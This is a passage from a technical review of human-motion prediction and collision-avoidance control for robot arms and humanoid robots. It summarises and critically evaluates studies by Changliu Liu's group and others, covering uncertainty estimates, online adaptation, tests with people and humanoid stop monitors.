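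The ellipsoid gives the safe set algorithm the range of human movement it needs. The fast planner considers the velocities that would carry the wrist to points in the ellipsoid and limits the arm's command based on the worst of them. The arm therefore has more freedom when the forecast is more certain. Liu and Tomizuka had developed this way of estimating uncertainty in *Safe Exploration* (2015), because the original algorithm did not capture how uncertainty changes during an interaction. They tested the method in simulation.

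Most of the true positions in the assembly recordings fell inside the ellipsoids, though Cheng and colleagues give no exact rate. When the wrist suddenly sped up, the prediction could not keep up. This is a serious weakness for safety because the arm has the least time to react to abrupt movements. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% region would miss the true position in one forecast in 20, or about once a second at this camera rate. The planner could use a 99.9% region, which extends 4.0 standard deviations instead of 2.8, but the normal distribution is least reliable for rare, sudden movements. A limit based on the person's maximum speed is more cautious and does not depend on the forecast.

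More recent work outside Liu's group takes the uncertainty from the network itself. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, trained a recurrent network to output a mean and a variance for each future coordinate of a person's palm. Their controller widens the safety margin when the variance is high and narrows it when the variance is low. They designed it this way because many earlier controllers based on barrier functions react only to the present position, and those that look ahead treat the forecast as certain. In tests on a six-joint arm, first with a mock hand that another robot moved and then with people, they found far fewer violations of the safe distance than with existing methods.

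The two ways of measuring uncertainty can fail in different ways. A variance learned in training reflects how much movement varied in the training recordings, so it may be too small for someone who moves unlike anyone in them. The estimate of Cheng and colleagues adjusts to the person being watched, but only after the predictor has made errors on that person.

### Intentions and whole arms

Cheng and colleagues split their Kinect recordings by trajectory and did not report a test on a person absent from the training data. *Adaptable Human Intention and Trajectory Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Abuduweili, Li and Liu, 2019) reports such a test, using 12 actions involved in making a birthday card. One person performed each action 50 times for training, and a second person performed each action ten times for testing.

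Their predictor also drops the separate recognition module. A single recurrent network forecasts both the wrist's path and the person's intention, meaning which of the 12 actions is under way. One part encodes the past 20 positions and velocities, and another predicts the next ten positions, about half a second of movement. A classifier then identifies the action from both the observed and the predicted movement. Learning both tasks together improved both results. The combined network identified 93.0% of the actions correctly, compared with 89.9% for a network trained only on intentions, and its squared error on the path was 5.5 cm² instead of 5.9.

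Abuduweili and colleagues wanted to adapt parameters deeper in the network, where the relationship between parameters and output is no longer linear. Their algorithm therefore calculates how the output responds to a small change in each parameter and applies the least-squares update to that linear approximation. It can also correct several recent errors at once. With five steps corrected together, the squared error for the second person fell by 28%, from 5.508 to 3.964 cm², and the accuracy of intention predictions rose from 93.0% to 94.6%.

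Adapting the encoder's 12,288 parameters took 0.3 seconds per sample, even on a graphics processor, so more than half of the half-second covered by each forecast had passed before it was ready. Adapting only the 192 parameters of the classifier's last layer took 0.03 seconds. The accuracy results come from one new person and a task in which every object had a fixed place. Abuduweili and colleagues had not yet connected the predictor to a robot. A closed-loop test, in which predictions steer a real robot, followed in *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (2020).

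None of these predictors covered the elbow, which a robot arm can hit as easily as the hand. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Human Motion Prediction Using Adaptable Recurrent Neural Networks and Inverse Kinematics*, extended the forecast to the whole arm. A recurrent network predicts the wrist one step ahead, and the system feeds each prediction back in to obtain the next. For the elbow, Ruixuan Liu and Changliu Liu used geometry instead of another network. They treated the person's arm as a mechanism with three joints at the shoulder and two at the elbow. If $q$ contains the present joint angles and the network expects the wrist to move from $p$ to $\hat{p}$, the new angles are

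$$\hat{q} = q + A\,J(q)^\top(\hat{p} - p)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the wrist moves when each joint turns a little, and its transpose converts the expected wrist movement into changes in the joint angles. $A$ adjusts how much each joint contributes, and the system adapts it to the person. For instance, when a worker rests an elbow on the table, the shoulder contributes less. The predicted positions always fit an arm with bones of fixed length, but a network that predicts the elbow and wrist separately would not guarantee this.

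The system adapts both $A$ and the last layer of the wrist network with a modified Kalman filter instead of recursive least squares. A Kalman filter weighs each new measurement against the current estimate according to how noisy each is. Ruixuan Liu explains in the thesis that ordinary recursive least squares is laborious to tune because it has no model of the noise. The modified filter has a forgetting factor, and it smooths successive corrections so that one bad measurement does not disrupt the forecast. If the robot blocks the camera's view of the elbow, the system stops adapting and continues from its own prediction.

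Liu and Liu tested their method on recordings of seated people assembling Lego models, forecasting up to two seconds ahead. It was about 14% more accurate than existing methods in situations like those in the training data. In unfamiliar situations its maximum error stayed below 4 cm, which was 70% lower than for the other methods. Hiding part of the arm left the wrist forecast unchanged, and the elbow forecast varied 20% less than with the other methods. The advantage was larger in unfamiliar situations, as expected if the adaptation works. However, the seated setting made prediction easier, because a seated worker's trunk hardly moves and the model does not have to predict it.

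Other researchers have since modeled mechanics as well as geometry. *A Recurrent Neural Network Enhanced Unscented Kalman Filter for Human Motion Prediction* (Wansong Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combines a recurrent network with a model of the arm's dynamics so that its predictions don't rely on recorded motion alone.

Ruixuan Liu's thesis also addresses the shortage of data before the predictor is used. For a network that classifies intentions, an algorithm finds the smallest change to a recorded movement that would alter the network's classification. A human expert decides whether the altered movement shows a different intention, and the network is then retrained with the new example. This makes the classifier less sensitive to small measurement errors, whereas online adaptation handles people and tasks missing from the data.

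### Predictions that depend on the robot's own plan

The predictors described so far forecast where the wrist will go but not how that would change if the robot moved differently. A person reaching for a part may switch to another on seeing the robot go for the same one. The RSIS model allowed for such reactions through features like the distance to the robot, and Liu returned to the problem with Ravi Pandya, also at Carnegie Mellon, in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022). Because a robot can only stay safe with respect to its own model of the person, they let the robot choose some of its movements to learn more about the person, within the limits of the safety controller.

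Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, made the forecast depend on the robot's plan. Researchers in automated driving already had such models but trained them on enormous datasets, which do not exist for most factory tasks. Pandya and colleagues separated the goal $g$ that a person would choose alone from the goal $g_H$ that the person ends up choosing when the robot heads for $g_R$:

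$$P(g_H \mid g_R) = \sum_g P(g_H \mid g, g_R)\,P(g)$$

An ordinary predictor supplies $P(g)$ from the person's movement so far. The other factor comes from a hand-written score, in which a lower value makes a goal more likely:

$$s = 2\,\|x_H - g_H\| - 0.9\,\|g_H - g_R\| + 2\,\|g_H - g\|$$

People therefore tend to choose goals that are close to them, far from the robot's goal and close to their original choice. Suppose two goals are 1 unit apart, the person stands halfway between them, and the original choice is the left one. If the robot goes right, the scores are 0.1 for left and 3.0 for right. If the robot goes left, they are 1.0 and 2.1. The probability of choosing a goal with score $s$ is proportional to $e^{-s}$, so the chance that the person switches to the right goal is 5% if the robot goes right and 25% if it goes left.

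The robot uses this forecast to choose its own goal. If the person seems to have decided, it picks the goal least likely to change that decision. If the person seems unsure, it picks the goal that should lead to the shortest total distance for both. In simulation, an undecided person changed goals in 18% of the games with this robot and in 61% with one that took the nearest goal. With a neural network trained on 3.5 million examples, the figure was 17%, so the hand-written score did almost as well without that data. However, the simulated people followed rules much like those in the score.

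Real people behaved less predictably. In a study with 21 participants, each moved a hand in front of a camera to steer a figure on a screen and collect diamonds alongside a virtual robot. Teams collected an average of 18.9 with a simple robot that took the nearest goal, 17.1 with one that modelled the person's reactions, and 15.2 with one that avoided the person's predicted goal but ignored its own influence. People could easily predict what the simple robot would do and work around it. Even so, 47% chose the robot that modelled their reactions as their favourite, and only 19% preferred the simple one. There were 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which Pandya and colleagues express as a safety probability of 99.96%. At ten steps a second, that is about one collision every five minutes, which is acceptable in a screen-based game but would be too frequent for someone working beside an industrial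 arm.

Pandya and colleagues used the same weights in the score for everyone and left adapting them online for future work. So although this predictor can respond to the robot's plan, it does not learn how readily a particular person gives way.

A single ellipsoid also works poorly when a person could have more than one goal. If the person may reach for either of two boxes, the ellipsoid has to cover both boxes and the space between them. *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, Wei and Liu, 2023) extends the safe set algorithm to such cases by using a separate range of uncertainty for each possibility.

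*SM2ITH* (D'Orazio, Samavi and colleagues, 2025), from another group, models people's reactions as changes in movement instead of goals. It plans motion for robot arms on wheeled bases that have to pass among people. If a planner ignores that people make way, every route through a crowd can look blocked and the robot freezes. *SM2ITH* assumes that each person chooses the collision-free velocity closest to the one they want. It includes this rule in the robot's planning problem, so the robot's path and the people's responses are computed together. In experiments on two robots, it did better than planners that forecast people's paths without regard to the robot's plan.

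The method depends on people moving out of the robot's way roughly as the rule predicts. D'Orazio and colleagues limit how fast the robot may approach a collision and tested the method with people who behaved adversarially, but the limit uses the predicted positions. The rule describes how people walk, representing each person as an upright cylinder, so it does not predict where a seated worker's hand will go.

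## Tests with people and the move to humanoid robots

A lower prediction error matters only if it makes the robot behave better near people, and testing that requires a complete system around the predictor. Liu's group used SERoCS, the safe and efficient robot collaborative system, which has three modules. The first monitors the scene, forecasts the person's movement and recognizes their plan, such as which of two places they will go to first. To recognize the plan, it draws the movement's path from three sides and passes the picture to an image-classification network. The second module chooses the robot's task, finds the object the person needs and works out how to grasp it by analogy with a familiar one. The third contains the slow and fast planners from the RSIS. In Liu and colleagues' example, a person fits two workpieces together, and the robot recognizes that the person now needs a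 tool to fasten them and hands it over.

### Predictions that steer a real arm

In *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (2020), Weiye Zhao, Liting Sun, Liu and Tomizuka tested four predictors on a real FANUC arm running SERoCS. Two were linear models and two were neural networks, and one of each kind adapted online. The arm had to fetch a disk and a memory module while a person nearby made one of four scripted movements with the right hand. They ran 80 trials with each predictor, 20 for each movement, and another 80 in which the robot had no forecast and reacted only to the person's current position.

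The researchers told the person to ignore the robot unless safety required otherwise, with emergency brakes as a backup. This made the test harder for the robot, because people normally make way. But the researchers also made it easier by giving the predictors the correct action label in advance. They did not state how many people took part.

They measured safety as the shortest distance between the person and the arm at each moment, averaged over the trial. Efficiency is the arm's average distance from its target when nobody is in the way, divided by the same average during the trial. A score of 0.5 means the arm was, on average, twice as far from its target with the person present. The score does not measure how long the job took.

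| Predictor | Prediction error (m) | Average closest distance (m) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.255 | 0.659 |
| Adaptive network | 0.121 | 0.560 | 0.547 |
| Adaptive linear model | 0.145 | 0.558 | 0.574 |
| Fixed network | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.398 |
| Fixed linear model | 0.468 | 0.921 | 0.354 |

Without a forecast, the average distance was below the 0.3 m that the researchers regarded as the minimum for safe interaction. Three of the predictors roughly doubled it, and the fixed linear model more than tripled it. That model was also the least accurate, so a large distance does not mean the forecast was good. With it, the arm stayed far away because it was avoiding places where the person was not going to be. If the model's error of 0.468 m is an average per position, it did worse than assuming that the hand would stay where it was, because even a fast-moving hand covers only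 about 0.24 m in the time the forecasts span.

Comparing the other three predictors is more informative because the robot kept almost the same distance with each. It scored 0.398 on efficiency with the fixed network, 0.547 with the adaptive network and 0.574 with the adaptive linear model. Adaptation recovered 57% of the efficiency that the fixed network had lost relative to the robot without prediction, and 72% of what the fixed linear model had lost. This is good evidence for online adaptation. The evidence for using a neural network is weaker, because the adaptive linear model was more efficient than the adaptive network, though slightly less accurate.

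In their abstract, the researchers wrote that prediction significantly improved both efficiency and safety. Their figures support only the safety claim, because the robot without prediction had the highest efficiency. Some loss of efficiency is to be expected when a robot keeps twice as far away. A fairer comparison of efficiency, which they did not run, would give the robot without prediction a larger safety margin so that it kept the same distance as the others.

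The average can also hide near misses. For the adaptive network, the reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.37 m around an average of 0.56 m, so the arm was probably closer than 0.3 m some of the time. The smallest distance in each trial would have been more useful. Prediction may also have helped more in this setup because the short-term planner ran only once a second. A robot that reacts so rarely has more to gain from a forecast than one that corrects its motion many times a second.

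### The demonstration for Ford

A later project tested whether prediction could save time on a shared job. In October 2022, after three years of Ford-funded work, Liu's group showed Ford researchers a robot arm holding a wooden box with differently shaped holes in its sides. A person picked up blocks and inserted them, and the robot turned the box to present the right hole. The box stood in for a part such as an engine block, which is too heavy for a worker to turn by hand.

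Liu said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Anticipating a Partner's Moves* that the conventional approach "is to first see which block the human picks," which she called slow. Her group's robot predicted which block the person wanted, so it could begin turning the box earlier. It also adapted its predictions to each worker.

Five people did each task twice, according to Carnegie Mellon University's project page. They could insert the blocks in any order, and the blocks' arrangement on the table varied. The robot let the person's right hand come close, because the task required it, but kept away from the head and the rest of the body. The arm backed off when a person leaned in to pick up a block and returned once they moved away.

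The group compared this with a robot that turned the box only when the person pressed a key, and found that the predictive robot was faster. *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a gain of about 15–20% for a co-assembly task with a Kinova Gen3 arm. However, the keyboard robot is not the conventional approach that Liu described. Part of the time saved must come from not having to reach for a keyboard, and a robot that waited to see which block the person picked up would save that time too. The comparison therefore shows that an automatic assistant is faster than one controlled by hand, but not how much of the gain came from prediction.

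Greg Linkowski, a robotics research engineer at Ford, called the demonstration "an interesting proof of concept". According to the university's account, it was impossible to say whether the engine assembly task would ever go into use. Liu and Linkowski were discussing extending the work to several robots and workers.

### From one distance to hundreds

Since 2025, much of the group's published safety work has used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In the abstract of a talk at Notre Dame, *Scaling Robot Safety in the Age of Humanoids and Generative AI*, Liu explains that classical methods give rigorous guarantees for simple machines but scale poorly as the number of quantities needed to describe the robot grows.

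For a single arm in open space, SSA could use one safety index, based on the arm's closest point to the person. A humanoid reaching into a cupboard may have its hand near one wall, its elbow near another and its forearm near its own chest. Moving the closest point to safety can push another part of the body into something else, so the controller needs a separate index for every pair of objects that might collide. The group models the G1 as 19 spheres. With ten obstacles, there are 190 pairs of spheres and obstacles, plus 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other, for a total of 219. With 50 obstacles, the total is 979.

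*SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for testing safety methods on such problems. Users can change the robot, task, ordinary controller or safety method without rewriting the rest. As in the RSIS, the safety method corrects the ordinary controller's commands. In one simulated test, the robot had to reach its goals within 200 steps without a collision. The table gives the success rates in the most crowded settings with moving obstacles.

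| Safety method | Whole robot moves | Upper body only |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 78% | 82% |
| Barrier function | 85% | 48% |
| Hybrid of the two | 85% | 80% |
| Sliding mode | 47% | 95% |
| Potential field | 57% | 42% |

The hybrid is the method that did best in Wei and Liu's 2019 comparison. The sliding-mode method pushes the command away from the most urgent danger, and the potential-field method adds a repulsive force at the robot's nearest point. No method was best in both settings. SSA and the hybrid were the most consistent, but each failed in at least 15% of these runs, even though the researchers had selected settings in which success was possible.

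SPARK is the only one of the group's four humanoid safety projects in which the real robot had to avoid a person. A headset tracked the person's hands, and the G1 moved its arms and waist to avoid them, first while holding a pose and then while tracing a circle with its right hand. In another case, an operator steered the robot toward an object on a table, and the robot yielded when a second person reached for the same object. Sun and colleagues reported no distances or failure rates for these demonstrations. The system treated the hands as moving obstacles, and the paper mentions a human motion predictor only as something a warehouse robot might need.

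The toolkit also simplifies the robot more than the group's work on arms did. It assumes that the joints can reach any commanded speed instantly, whereas the jerk-based version of SSA accounted for limits on how quickly they can change speed. The toolkit represents the legs as a base that can slide and turn, which leaves out balance.

### When the constraints conflict

Using many indices can also impose constraints that no command satisfies. Suppose the robot's wrist is between two shelves, 0.04 m from each, and the required distance is 0.05 m. Both indices are above zero, so each requires the wrist to move away from its shelf at a minimum speed of, say, 0.5 metres per second. If $v$ is the wrist's upward speed, the lower shelf requires $v \ge 0.5$ and the upper one $v \le -0.5$. The optimization has no solution, although the wrist could safely slide out between the shelves.

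Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, describe two other ways this can happen. A collision may be physically unavoidable, for example when an obstacle heads for a robot that is already boxed in. Or a limb may be in a pose from which it cannot move away as fast as its index requires. They consider it intractable to design hundreds of indices that never conflict, so they look for the command that breaks the rules least.

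Their projected safe set algorithm does this in two steps. The first ignores the task and finds the smallest relaxation $s$ that makes the safety limits compatible:

$$\min_{u_R,\,s}\; \|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L\,u_R \le S + s,\;\; s \ge 0,\;\; u_R \in \Omega$$

This is the linear limit from SSA, with one row for each pair whose index is at or above zero. The second step keeps the relaxation $s^*$ from the first and finds the command closest to the one the task requires:

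$$\min_{u_R}\; \|u_R - u_R^o\|_Q^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L\,u_R \le S + s^*,\;\; u_R \in \Omega$$

In the shelf example, the first step relaxes both limits by 0.5. The second step must then set $v$ to zero, but the wrist can still move along the gap.

A simpler method combines the two steps by adding a penalty for $s$ to the task's objective function. If an operator asks the wrist to move up at 1 metre per second, the task objective is $(v-1)^2$ and the penalty is $5\|s\|^2$, the best solution is $v = 0.09$, so the wrist still moves toward the upper shelf at 9 cm per second. A heavier penalty reduces this speed, but the right weight differs from task to task.

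Chen and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated tasks. The projected version broke the safety limits less than the penalty version did, and in every task it matched the best compromise between safety and tracking that they found by trying many penalty weights. Plain SSA did far worse, partly because they programmed it to pass the original command through unchanged whenever the limits conflicted. On the real G1, an operator wearing a headset steered both arms inside a cabinet and deliberately made risky movements, and the algorithm prevented the collisions these would have caused. The operator was the only participant, and the obstacles were the cabinet and the robot itself.

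The method lacks the guarantee that made SSA attractive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when a constraint has to be relaxed, they cannot bound how far the robot will violate the safety requirement. They also weighted every constraint equally, so the algorithm would relax the required distance from a person's hand as readily as the distance from a shelf. The weights can be changed, and would need to be for a robot working among people.

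### A stop button that can cause a fall

As a last resort, an industrial arm can brake and stay where it is, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto somebody. A humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to be a controlled movement into a stable stance, which may fail if the robot is off balance or has its arms in a tight space.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with Siemens, describes a network trained to estimate whether a robot can stop safely. From the robot's state, it estimates the probability that the stopping controller will reach the stable stance without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint passing its limit. If this probability gets too low, the robot should stop early, while it can still do so safely.

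To obtain training data, the researchers record the robot doing its normal job, load moments from the recording into a simulator and trigger the stop there. Each simulated stop gives one label, safe or unsafe. Because most moments are plainly safe and add little to the network's training, the researchers find the regions where the current network makes its largest errors, sample these more densely and train it again. In simulation, the network recognized 87.9% of unsafe states after training on 7,339 examples chosen this way. With uniform sampling, it recognized 78.3% after about as many examples and 89.2% after 12,564.

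The test with the real G1 used five new recordings of the robot carrying an object from a conveyor cart to another area. The network recognized 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, wrongly classifying the rest as unsafe. Sun and colleagues regard this caution as desirable because missing a danger is worse than stopping unnecessarily. But a robot that kept stopping unnecessarily would be hard to use in a factory.

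The labels for these recordings also came from simulated stops, so the test shows that the network's predictions match the simulator's in real situations, not that the real robot would have stopped safely. Most of the unsafe cases involved an arm hitting something while the legs stood still, so the results provide less evidence about falls than the motivation for the work might suggest. When the researchers raised the simulated floor friction beyond the training range, the network recognized 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%, because the robot tripped in ways the network had not encountered. Nobody shared the workspace with the robot, and the researchers left connecting the monitor to the robot's stop function for future work.

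Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial reliability level, because its most cautious setting recognized over 99% of unsafe states in simulation. This claim seems premature because the monitor recognized only 62% of safe states at that setting, and a reliability rating has to cover faults in the sensors, computers and motors as well as the network's errors.

Such a monitor helps little once a safe stop is impossible. Long, Abbeel and colleagues, mostly from Berkeley, address that case in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026). Like the monitor, their system learns to estimate whether a stop will work, but it also learns the stopping movement. If it estimates that a stop is unlikely to work, it hands control to a separate policy that damps the robot's fall.

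### Warning of a failure before it happens

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for estimating what will happen if the robot carries on, whereas the stoppability monitor concerns what would happen if it stopped. The method uses a signal $\ell$ that is above zero when the robot is in an unsafe state, such as leaning more than 45 degrees. The safety value $V$ is the highest level $\ell$ will ever reach from the present state under the robot's current controller. If $V$ is above zero, the robot is heading for a failure, even if it is still upright.

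The usual way to learn $V$ looks one step ahead. It sets the value of a state to the larger of the present signal and the estimated value of the next state. If a robot falls 30 steps after a push, news of the fall has to travel back through 30 successive estimates, and errors accumulate on the way. λ-reachability instead looks ahead a random number of steps $n$ and trains the network toward the worst signal in that stretch:

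$$y = \max\{\ell_t,\, \ell_{t+1},\, \dots,\, \ell_{t+n-1},\, b\}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how many steps ahead the method looks. The average is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps for the usual setting of 0.99, though the researchers capped $n$ at 200. With these settings, about 70% of the samples would include the fall 30 steps later, compared with practically none at $\lambda = 0.5$. The last term, $b$, is the network's estimate for the end of the stretch, which the method includes only with probability $\delta^n$. Chen and colleagues proved that for any $\delta$ below 1, repeated updates converge to a single answer, and that this answer approaches the true safety value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The proof applies to the ideal update, so it does not guarantee that a trained network is right about every state.

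On flat ground in simulation, the method missed only 0.2% of the states that led to a failure, compared with 49% for one-step learning. The researchers also pushed the real G1 in one test and threw balls at it in another, then applied the network to the recorded data. It missed 20% of the states that led to a loss of balance and 31% of those that led to a hit by a ball, compared with 45% and 72% for one-step learning. The average error of the estimated values also fell in both tests, which suggests that the network did not miss fewer states simply by predicting failure more often.

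For the pushes, a shorter horizon worked slightly better than the usual one. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy readings from the robot's own sensors make its distant future hard to predict. They also note that the method does not yet control anything. Rui Chen's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), presents λ-reachability alongside the projected SSA. λ-reachability improves the estimate of what is safe, and the projected SSA handles the conflicts that arise because these estimates are still imperfect.

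The people in these tests caused disturbances rather than working with the robot. A motion-capture system tracked each ball, and Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of the long horizon in that test partly to the ball's smooth, predictable path. A person's hand is harder to predict because it can change direction at any moment.
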